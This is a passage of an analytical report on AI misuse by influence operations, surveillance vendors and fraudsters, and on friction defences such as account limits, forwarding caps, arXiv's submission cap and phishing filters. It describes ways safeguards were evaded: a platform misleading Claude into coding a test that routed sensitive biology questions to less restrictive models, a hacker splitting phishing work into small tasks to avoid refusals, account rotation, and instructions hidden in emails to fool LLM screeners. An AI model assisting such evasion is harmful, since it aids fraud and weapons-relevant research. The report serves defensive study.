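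Some of the fakes got a public response. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). In Ecuador, the group spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. OpenAI based its rating partly on fact-checks and official denials such as these.

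The operators' own reports are a less reliable guide to what they achieved. They posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They then told their superiors that some schools had done so and sent photographs. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that OpenAI confirmed media coverage of the events, and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of the articles. But OpenAI also found that the operators exaggerated some successes and took credit for things they hadn't done, so their account of what happened inside the schools is weaker evidence than the published articles.

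A competent propagandist can write a script for a short recording in a few minutes. Without ChatGPT, the group would still have had its researchers, its false institute and a tense political situation to exploit. OpenAI concluded that the operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

#### Established outlets and volume

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that placed articles about the war between the US and Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitches, and offered the articles to real online publications. About a dozen publications, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, ran almost 100 of the articles. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four, although the articles often drew few comments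 or reactions. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

The table compares operations from both companies, including several that appear later in this section.

| Operation | Reported by | Where the material appeared | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Fake accounts on one platform | One |
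| LKM's news sites | Anthropic | Its own sites and fake X accounts | Two |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake X accounts and an invented news site | Two |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | Videos on several social media platforms | Three |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | A false research institute and social media posts | Low Three |
| Central African radio | Anthropic | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
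| Bogus Bylines | OpenAI | About a dozen real publications | Four |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI | Real news media, a false institute, and fake documents and recordings | Five |

LKM published about 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines but got a much lower rating. One explanation is that Bogus Bylines had persuaded editors to publish its articles, while LKM had to build an audience for each of its sites. This fits Anthropic's other cases, in which it found the widest real reach when state media distributed the material. For example, staff at Russian state media used Claude as an extra sub-editor, and at least one piece of their work aired on television.

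This pattern comes from a small, selected set of cases, and the scale has weaknesses. It measures how far material spreads but not whether anyone believed it. The companies also have to judge what counts as spreading. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. It rated the Malaysian operation Category Two because the operation appeared on several platforms without a wider audience.

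A rating can also depend on the operators' exaggerated claims. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a Category Three rating to Stop News, a Russian operation, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI later acknowledged that outside researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, had found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation's YouTube and TikTok channels had only about 1,900 followers each.

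### Operations stopped early

A provider may see propagandists plan a campaign and write the material before anyone publishes it, which is one clear advantage over a social media company. Anthropic says it stopped LKM's network before it could build a real audience, one of the company's main claims that monitoring prevented harm.

The dates make that claim less convincing. LKM registered its sites in mid-2025, and on 11 September they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the ban came almost three months later at the earliest. By then the network had published thousands of articles and still had few readers. It may have failed because people had no reason to visit its sites, rather than because it ran out of time.

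A case involving a surveillance platform provides better evidence of early disruption. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence company that outside research describes as Israeli-Singaporean. The user had Claude read social media posts in batches of about 25 and estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake accounts. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found an S2T brochure that described using fake accounts to enter private chat groups, collect lists of members and then attack their devices. Anthropic caught the new platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the user had taken those later steps against real targets.

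Even here, the ban may only have delayed the platform. The brochure shows that S2T offered similar services before this use of Claude, and a competent programmer could connect the same system to another model. A delay would still protect the people whose posts the system would have sorted in the meantime.

None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI reported, in May 2024, rated above Category Two. Such low ratings don't prove that early bans work, because most influence operations fail even when AI companies don't intervene. Suppose that one small operation in 20 would eventually find a real audience. A company that stopped 20 of them early would prevent one success, but nobody could tell which one, and the other 19 would have failed anyway. Companies could help show whether early bans work by publishing when each operation first used their models, when they banned it, and how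 large its audience was on that day and six months later.

The operations with the best outlets had generally been running for some time. Bogus Bylines placed its first known article in July 2025 and its latest in October 2026, the month OpenAI reported the ban. The Central African station was nine years old. Operations like these lose a writing tool when they are banned, but they keep their editors, transmitters and staff.

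In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of Russian users who had hidden their location and promoted the International Burke Institute with posts generated by ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This supposed research institute in Israel copied academic work and listed experts who had never heard of it. Its website, too, outlasted the ban and was still adding material about a week later, according to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI noted that the institute's Telegram channel for American readers had promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Given this garbled English, the operators had evidently not used ChatGPT for everything.

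OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's ban alone would have left the operators with all their social media accounts. Meta also found that the operators had tried to plant invented research papers on genuine academic websites. Brandt argues for regular reports like OpenAI's because an AI company may notice an operation that social media companies and governments have missed.

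### Operators who came back

The best-documented case of an operator returning after a ban involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised where the requests came from. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

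The platform also started sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' less restrictive models. Its developers wrote a test that failed if one of these questions reached Claude. They told Claude the purpose was to deal with excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code. Users of the platform continued to get editorial help from Claude with research papers. This is direct evidence of displacement, both to new accounts at the same company and to other companies' models.

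The platform may have recovered unusually quickly because evading bans was its business. But individuals also get around bans. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing invented news for supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A program sent Claude requests for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expects this person to try again and has built detectors for the same pattern of behaviour.

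The Stop News operation also returned. A year after first reporting it, OpenAI found that it was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could block the ChatGPT accounts, but not the services that made the videos.

Sharing information sometimes helps companies track people across services. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found an operation on Claude that wrote political posts for Kenya in batches of 50 and made them look like spontaneous comments by citizens. It isn't clear whether the user had moved to Claude after a ban or had used both services all along. Identifying a returning group can be hard even within one company's records. OpenAI saw similarities between a China-linked campaign it reported in June 2026 and one from October 2025, but not enough to establish that the same people ran both.

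Some operators don't need to regain access after a ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the national intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system uses a language model on the service's own computers to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic's ban therefore stopped the consultant's design work but left the system running. Its users can summarise as many intercepted messages as their computers can handle, and no AI company will see the requests.

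These cases probably understate how often people come back, because a company that doesn't recognise a returning user simply counts a new customer.

### Which cases the companies report

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Its September report describes nine influence operations and one scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists four covert influence operations and two named scams. These counts depend on which cases investigators considered worth publishing, so they don't show that propaganda is more common than fraud.

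The reports also cover only a tiny share of enforcement. Anthropic's report describes a few dozen operations over nine months, but the company banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026. Neither company estimates how many operations it missed. The case descriptions would look much the same whether monitoring caught nine influence operations out of ten or nine out of 900.

Anthropic's investigators found seven of the nine influence operations themselves, which is evidence that monitoring can uncover misuse without outside help. Anthropic learned of the other two from tips, including the radio operation, which had the highest rating. An outside investigative group had noticed that operation, which Anthropic's own systems apparently had not flagged.

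Many of the users Anthropic caught had also revealed to Claude who they were or what they were doing. The Bangladeshi user's program was called "fake_news_3.py". Users at three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their locations but repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversation. The Russian procurement manager wrote about avoiding trade controls. Investigators have less evidence when a user asks only for translations and doesn't reveal the purpose, so careful operators probably make up a smaller share of the people in these reports than of misusers in general.

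Users who hid their purpose also got more help from the model. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker who was building phishing pages, but it refused less often when the hacker split the work into small, ordinary web design tasks. Anthropic caught this person too, after they had used 16 free accounts.

A company may have its own interests in a case it reports. In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two China-linked campaigns, one of which criticised the building of data centres in the US. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI wasn't neutral, since it had sought to raise hundreds of millions of dollars to build data centres there. However, OpenAI's ratings don't suggest exaggeration. It put the campaigns in Categories One and Two, and said it had found no evidence that the data centre campaign had meaningfully spread beyond its own activity.

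Outsiders can check what an operation published more easily than what its members typed to the AI. Anyone can visit LKM's sites or look for the denial in Bolivia, and other investigators had independently described S2T's products and the radio station's origins. But only the companies have the conversations, so outsiders must rely almost entirely on them for what Claude refused, how much work it saved and how quickly a banned user returned.

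## Before-and-after evidence on limits, fees and delays

Unlike monitoring, which works only on the misusers a provider finds, friction such as a fee or a delay applies to every user. It can still burden misusers most if they need far more actions than honest users do, or gain far less from each one.

For someone who sends messages, the sum is:

profit per message = p × v − c

Here p is the chance that a message succeeds, v is what the sender gains when it does, and c is the cost of sending it. If one spam message in 100,000 succeeds and brings in $500, each message earns half a cent on average, so a one-cent charge makes the scheme lose money. If a carefully prepared fraud succeeds 1% of the time and brings in $5,000, each message earns $50 on average, and the same charge barely reduces the profit.

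The table adds two cases in between. In the first, the payment fraud from the earlier worked example, two of 20,000 recipients lose $1,000 each. The second combines the 10.4% click rate for personal AI emails in Braunschweig with the middle guess by Heiding and colleagues that 2.35% of clicks end in a loss, at $136 each.

| Message | Chance of success | Gain | Average gain per message | After a one-cent charge |
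| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass spam | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $0.005 | −$0.005 |
| Payment message to 20,000 people | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.09 |
| Personal AI-written phishing | about 1 in 410 | $136 | $0.33 | $0.32 |
| Carefully targeted fraud | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $50 | $49.99 |

AI makes friction less effective by raising the response rate, p, at very little cost. In Braunschweig, staff with public profiles clicked on the personalised AI emails about twice as often as on the generic human-written one. The charge per email needed to cancel the sender's gain therefore also doubles, from about 16 cents to 33. At 33 cents, a bank would pay $6,600 to send an honest notice to 20,000 customers, and a choir would probably stop sending its newsletter.

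### Charging for email in computing time

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders should have to use computing time for each email instead of paying money. This idea is called proof-of-work, and its best-known version is hashcash. The sender's computer has to find a string of characters that a standard scrambling function turns into a number starting with a set quantity of zeros. It can do this only by trying one string after another, but the recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. The string contains the recipient's address and the time, so each email needs a new one.

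Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, so each machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to cover that cost. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds to solve for each email would limit a machine to that number.

But advertisers could afford to pay more. Only about 0.003% of spam led to a sale, but a mortgage lead was worth $50, so each email was worth 0.15 cents to the advertiser. Laurie and Clayton therefore assumed that the price could return to the 0.1 cents per email that spammers had once charged. To clear $1 a day per machine after costs, a spammer would then need to send only 2,000 emails, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

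Spammers could also use other people's computers. Viruses had already given criminals control of huge numbers of home machines, and owners would find it hard to notice puzzles being solved in the background. In the formula, c then falls on the owner, so a puzzle can't make spam unprofitable and can only limit how much each machine sends. Laurie and Clayton calculated that if spammers controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day.

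The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some honest users would still have exceeded the limits. Laurie and Clayton looked at one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that between 0.62% and 1.56% sent more than the daily limits would allow. Between 5% and 13% sent more than the hourly limits would allow, because a spammer's machines run all night while many honest users send a batch of emails and then switch off their computer. With the 346-second puzzle, a clerk with 30 payment reminders to send would wait almost three hours.

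Later proposals tried to reduce the burden on honest senders. CircleID describes one by Camp and Liu, who noticed that a machine that suddenly starts sending email is a spammer's more than 95% of the time, and wanted to treat established senders more leniently. According to the same article, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made the original scheme unusable. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring the puzzle only for email that a spam filter had already flagged as suspicious.

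Both proposals lose the main advantage of friction, which is that nobody has to decide who looks suspicious. But they make a wrong decision less harmful, because a legitimate email that a filter misjudges arrives a few minutes late instead of disappearing.

Laurie and Clayton's figures are over 20 years old, but AI companies have the same problem with stolen access. The provider's fees don't deter a criminal who translates messages with a key stolen from a business customer, because that customer gets the bill.

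### Sign-up checks, limits and prices at the AI company

A provider can raise fraudsters' cost per message without charging for each one. Suppose that opening an account costs F, counting effort at its value in money, and that the account can produce N messages before a limit or a ban stops it. Each message then costs the fraudster F ÷ N. If an account costs $3 and lasts for 500 messages, each message costs 0.6 cents, which is just enough to make the mass spam in the table unprofitable. That is only 6% of the gain from the payment message, and it makes no difference to the targeted fraud, where the gain from one message is many times the cost of the account.

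The honest clerk also pays $3, but only once, and keeps the account for years. An identity check is therefore much more useful when the provider is good at finding and banning misusers, because each ban makes them pay again. It is less useful if misusers can buy ready-made accounts in bulk or use somebody else's documents.

Providers use all of these measures. They limit free accounts and charge for larger allowances, and in April 2025 OpenAI began to ask organisations for government ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its developer interface. No large provider appears to have published misuse rates from before and after introducing an identity check, so the effect of these checks is unknown.

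The case reports contain little evidence. The Iranian hacker went through 16 free accounts and the Bangladeshi propagandist went through 29 accounts, so the limits and bans inconvenienced them but didn't stop them. The operators who gave scientists covert access to Claude were back within days, on ordinary paid subscriptions. All three cases involve people who persisted, and anyone who gave up when asked for identification would never appear in a report.

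There is a little more evidence that price limits misuse. Cost was the main reason the scam workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues didn't automate whole conversations. This protection weakens whenever AI gets cheaper. It never stopped people from misusing AI for small amounts of writing, and the radio operation in the Central African Republic needed only basic subscriptions.

A provider could measure the effect of a phone or identity check fairly easily by requiring it for a random half of new accounts, then comparing how many accounts in each half it later bans for fraud and how many people abandon the sign-up. The abandoned sign-ups would matter as much as the bans, because most people who leave are presumably honest.

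### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp once let users forward a message to 256 chats at a time. It cut this limit to 20 in 2018 and later to five. On 7 April 2020, it introduced a limit of one chat at a time for "highly forwarded" messages, which had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020).

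WhatsApp announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages two weeks after the change, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The figure covered all countries, according to a company statement quoted by 9to5Google (2020).

The limit itself accounts for part of the 70% fall. If people had been forwarding such messages to an average of 3.3 chats at a time and could now forward them to only one, the number of forwards would fall by 70% even if just as many people forwarded them. That is a real reduction in reach, but it doesn't mean that people lost interest in rumours.

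The timing also makes the figure hard to interpret. In March 2020 people were frightened and stuck at home, and they may have forwarded much more than usual. Companies tend to act when a problem is at its worst, so some of the improvement afterwards would have come anyway. WhatsApp changed the rule for everyone at once, which left no users under the old rule for comparison.

Users can also get round the limit. Poynter (2018) reported that people in Brazil were already saving images to their phones and sending them again as new messages, which removed the label marking them as forwarded. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups that discussed Brazilian politics and found the limits easy to circumvent. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the label. If WhatsApp's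 70% figure relies on the same counter as the label, it leaves out copies like these.

#### A simulation of slower rumours

A simulation can compare different limits under otherwise identical conditions, which WhatsApp's own figures can't. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, collected images from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and built a map of the groups in each country by linking any two that shared a member. They then treated a rumour like an infection:

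1. One randomly chosen user starts with the rumour and sends it to some of their groups, up to the forwarding limit.
2. Everyone in those groups has now seen it, and each of them has some chance of passing it on.
3. Those who do so send it to their own groups, again up to the limit.
4. The process repeats until the rumour stops spreading or has reached everyone.

A limit of five slowed the spread by up to about a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. But a rumour that people were very keen to share still reached the whole network quickly.

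The delay can stop a weaker rumour. About 80% of the images in the real data disappeared within two days, and an image that spreads slowly may die out before most people see it. With a stronger rumour, the delay gives fact-checkers and WhatsApp time to respond. Melo and Vieira's team suggested temporarily restricting suspect users and content, especially during elections.

The simulation assumed that nobody got around the limit, and it left out private chats, where most WhatsApp conversations take place. The limit also doesn't stop a propagandist who has an AI model write a new version of the rumour for each group. It doesn't apply to these messages because they aren't forwarded, so the propagandist needs only enough accounts to post them.

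### Names on emails and text messages

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo introduced new rules for bulk email senders. Google's strictest rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must prove that an email comes from the domain it names, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%.

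Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, those without proof of where they came from, and put the reduction for 2024 at 265 billion. The drop shows that senders obeyed the rule, but not how much fraud the rule prevented, because an honest shop that corrects its email settings lowers the count just as much as a spammer who gives up.

The rule makes it harder to send an email under the bank's own domain. But the fraudster in the payment example uses a lookalike domain, which they can register and authenticate. They could also stay under the threshold by sending 4,000 messages from each of five domains. At $10 a domain, that adds a quarter of a cent to the cost of each message, against an average gain of ten cents.

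#### Singapore's register of sender names

A business that sends text messages can often display a name instead of its phone number. In Singapore, fraudsters could once use a bank's name this way, and the victim's phone grouped the fake message with the bank's real ones. In a wave of such messages that peaked in December 2021, about 790 customers of the bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million.

Singapore opened a register of sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory on 31 January 2023. Since then, messages from organisations that haven't registered their name have been labelled "Likely-SCAM". The government reported that text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022.

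That comparison starts with the OCBC wave, so cases would probably have fallen sharply without any register. Banks had also removed clickable links from their texts and emails in January 2022, after the regulator told them to. The 64% fall came before registration was compulsory, so it can't measure the effect of the rule that applies now.

The register still has an advantage over a flat fee, because a real bank can easily prove its name and a fraudster can't at any price, however good the translation. Fraudsters can respond by writing from an ordinary phone number or another messaging app. Their messages then lack the bank's name, which should lower p, but a fall in scams by text could partly be a move to those other channels.

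### Delays on bank payments

A bank can add a delay at the last step, when the victim tries to send the money. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. After the OCBC case, banks in Singapore made customers wait at least 12 hours before using a newly activated digital token, the part of a banking app that approves payments.

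A delay mainly lowers p, because many frauds depend on urgency and a victim may use the wait to talk to a relative or ring the bank. It hardly changes c, since it costs the fraudster almost nothing directly. In Singapore the wait also gives customers time to notice that somebody has set up their account on another phone. The delay should do much less against romance-baiting, where the scammer has had weeks to build trust and can warn the victim in advance that the bank will be difficult.

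The effect of the British rule is very hard to isolate because new rules on bank reimbursement had begun three weeks earlier, giving banks another reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule applies only to payments that a bank already suspects, so, like a filter, it works only if the bank recognises the fraud. Its advantage over a filter is that staff can question the customer before deciding.

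A better test would compare similar suspicious payments. A bank could hold a random half of its borderline payments for a day, let the rest through with a warning, and count how many customers in each group later report a fraud. It would also have to count how many honest customers missed a deadline, such as the completion date for a house purchase.

### Books, bug reports and public comments

Much AI writing is not criminal, but its volume overwhelms the people who have to read it. When the magazine *Clarkesworld* closed its submissions, it kept out honest writers too. In September 2023 Amazon took a less restrictive approach and limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year, far more than an honest novelist needs. Amazon said at the time that it had not seen a spike in new titles, so there was no clear earlier surge against which to measure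 the limit's effect.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a bug-bounty programme that paid people for reporting security weaknesses. By 2025 its developers were receiving many plausible AI-written reports of weaknesses that didn't exist, and fewer than 5% of reports proved correct. They stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In the formula, this lowers v, the reward for a successful report, and doesn't change c. It removes the reason to send speculative reports in bulk, but it also takes money from the researchers whose reports were right. AI models became much better at finding real weaknesses during the same year, so any later improvement can't be attributed to ending the payments alone.

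Public consultations are harder to protect, because officials have a duty to hear from everyone. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million using software that invented the names, so a limit of one comment per name would not have stopped them. A strict identity check might have, but it would also deter honest citizens who don't want to give the government their identity documents in order to criticise it. AI adds to the problem because it can word every comment differently, as in the Idaho consultation, so officials can't remove the fakes by discarding duplicates.

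### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

The clearest recent test involves arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission for basic standards. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter, whatever their subject, to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Authors can still revise posted papers, but only once a week after the fifth version.

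Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained why arXiv introduced its new cap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. The cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

| Month | Submissions |
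| --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, with the cap | 42,152 |

Submissions reached a record in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They rose by 1,789, or 4.4%, from September. October had one more day than September but the same number of weekdays, so the daily rate rose by 1% if weekends are counted and by 4.4% if they are not.

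The cap's effect depends on how many submissions October would have had without it, which can only be estimated. If submissions had kept growing at their average rate over the previous two years, about 2.8% a month, October's total would have been roughly 41,500. The actual total was slightly higher, so by this measure the cap had no visible effect.

Another reasonable estimate leads to the opposite conclusion. In 2024, submissions rose by about 18% between September and October, from 20,569 to just over 24,000. The same percentage rise in 2026 would have produced around 47,500 submissions, so by this estimate the cap coincided with a shortfall of more than 5,000. One earlier autumn is weak evidence, particularly because the dates of big computer science conferences vary from year to year. Still, whether the cap appears to have had no effect or quite a large one depends on which of two reasonable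 baselines is used.

#### Two explanations for the same total

A total also doesn't show who submitted the papers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people submitted six papers each in September and everyone else submitted 34,363 between them. If the cap held the 1,000 to two papers each in October, they submitted 2,000, and everyone else must have submitted 40,152, or 17% more than in September. In that case the cap did what arXiv wanted, but the total still rose because of ordinary autumn growth.

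Alternatively, the 1,000 may have asked their co-authors to submit papers for them. They would then still account for 6,000 papers, while the number from everyone else would have risen by 5% to 36,152. The total would again be 42,152, even though the cap had achieved nothing.

The rule is easy to evade in this way because it applies only to the person who submits, not to the other authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. arXiv could find out how common this is by counting the people who appear as authors, in any position, on more than two of the month's new papers.

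arXiv needs to reduce the workload of its staff and moderators more than the total number of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, complained in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors was sending many low-quality papers and taking up far too much of the moderators' time, so that good papers could wait for days or weeks. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, about 22 for every 100 papers. If October's 42,152 papers generated only 6,000 requests, the cap would be a success despite the record number of submissions.

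The share of papers that moderators reject would also help show how submitters responded to the cap. It should fall if people sent only their best work, but it would stay the same if paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers for sale, spread their output over more submitters. Rejections were already rising before the cap, and the number of papers held for closer review was rising faster, according to CERN Courier.

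Other rule changes complicate comparisons over a longer period. Late in 2025 arXiv largely stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require each new author to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written papers. Any fall during 2027 could come from these changes, the cap or better screening tools. Authors had no chance to rush papers in before the cap, though, because arXiv announced it on the day it began.

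### Which honest users pay

The researcher Prachee Avasthi criticised arXiv's cap the day after it began. Her strongest point is that arXiv blamed a small share of authors but limited everybody. Submissions in its AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while those in other subjects had roughly doubled, yet the same cap applies to every subject. Avasthi (2026) lists those it will restrict, including a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis, and anyone with a conference deadline.

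These people submit in bursts, as did many of the email users in Laurie and Clayton's data. Under a limit of two papers a month, someone who submits only three papers in two years would break the limit if all three arrived in the same week. arXiv could avoid this with little downside by letting authors save unused submissions. An annual limit of 24 would allow the same total as two a month, though a paper mill could then send all 24 at once.

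Rejected papers also count towards the cap, because moderators have spent time on them. If a moderator wrongly rejects an honest author's paper, the author therefore also loses half of that month's allowance. Papers held for review can also prevent an author from submitting more, because of the limit of three active submissions. The authors most affected by slow moderation may therefore be the first to reach that limit.

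Avasthi notes that arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit. A paper mill can divide up its submissions this way at least as easily as an honest team can, while a researcher who works alone has no co-authors to share them with. Most limits per person or per account have this weakness, since an organised group can recruit more people or open more accounts. One fraudster can get around them with stolen identities, but a sole trader who needs to send a few hundred honest invoices cannot.

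The burden of identity checks falls on different people. The checks are a serious obstacle for a refugee without documents or a dissident who has good reason not to leave a record, but only a small nuisance for a clerk with a passport and a company email address. arXiv's endorsement rule is probably hardest on newcomers who don't know an established author. Registration rules for email and text messages are confusing for a small charity with no technical staff, though a bank's technical staff can handle them easily.

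Avasthi proposes a kind of friction that would burden honest researchers less than a flat cap or fee. Authors could attach the raw data, code and version history behind a paper, and arXiv could process those papers faster. A genuine research project produces these records anyway, while a paper mill would have to fabricate them. This would work only as long as convincing fake data remains harder to produce than convincing text. Some honest researchers, such as doctors who work with patients' records, also can't publish their data at all.

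## Field measurements of defences at the receiving end

A fraudster with a good translation still has to get a message requesting payment into an inbox, persuade a customer and collect the money. Some defences rely on bad or suspicious wording, so better AI writing weakens them. Others check the sender, the link or the receiving account, whatever the wording.

### Filters that read the words

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran ten phishing detectors on human-written and AI-written messages, and nine did worse on the AI-written ones. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance. SecureNet comes from academic research, and the other four in the table come from industry:

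| Detector | Human-written messages | AI-written messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SpamScanner | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues also measured persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority and friendliness. These were more common in phishing than in honest mail when humans wrote the messages, but the difference almost disappeared when AI wrote them. AI made both kinds of message more persuasive, usually with a larger increase for the honest ones. A filter that treats persuasion as a warning sign will therefore get worse as banks and shops use AI to write their letters, even if fraudsters change nothing.

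The human and AI messages came from different collections, so their topics may explain part of the gap. Rewording the same emails avoids that problem. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a test by Afane and colleagues in which AI rewording substantially lowered the accuracy of several filters, including Gmail's and SpamAssassin.

### AI agents that screen email

A language model can consider what a message asks for as well as how it reads. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 recognised phishing with over 90% accuracy. Attackers could still exploit the models, for example by hiding instructions to them in an email or by writing in another language.

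An agent's standing instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) gave 11 models ten sets of instructions and had them decide whether to follow or block the links in 2,000 invented emails. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. A company that tells its assistant to clear an inbox quickly could lose most of this protection without noticing.

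Litvak's best instructions told the model to compare the sender's domain with the link's. With them, one model caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the honest ones. At those rates, if one email in 100 is phishing, it would block about four honest emails for every phishing email it catches. The honest emails in the test were also unusually easy to recognise, since 98.4% had matching domains, while real companies often link to other firms' sites for documents or meetings.

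The fraudster in the payment example can use the same lookalike domain for the sender's address and the link. Litvak tested 73 emails of this kind. Models instructed to compare domains caught a smaller share of these emails than of ordinary phishing, in the worst case about half the share. When the models explained in detail why they let such an email through, 98% of the explanations relied on the matching domains. The models had followed their instructions correctly, but the fraudster controlled the domains they compared. Litvak suggests giving agents outside facts, such as how long ago the domain was registered.

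### The reputation of senders and links

Some defences don't depend on how a message is worded. Mail services already keep records of how senders and domains have behaved, and browsers warn people about known phishing pages. The bulk-sender rules described earlier make the mail services' records more useful by tying each email to a domain.

Defences that block domains are slow to catch new ones, which have no record. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked visits to real phishing pages. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Defenders detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived, and browser warnings took about another seven hours to reach their full effect, by which time most of the campaign was over. AI can write a new message in seconds, but a fraudster has to register and pay for each new domain, so fast domain blocking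 raises the fraudster's costs in a way that blocking particular wording doesn't.

### Training people to notice

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

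The training lowered the average click rate by about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since only 1% to 2% of recipients clicked on the least tempting email and over 30% clicked on the most tempting. A fraudster who uses AI to write a better email could easily gain more clicks than the training prevents. Over the whole trial, more than 56% of staff clicked at least once.

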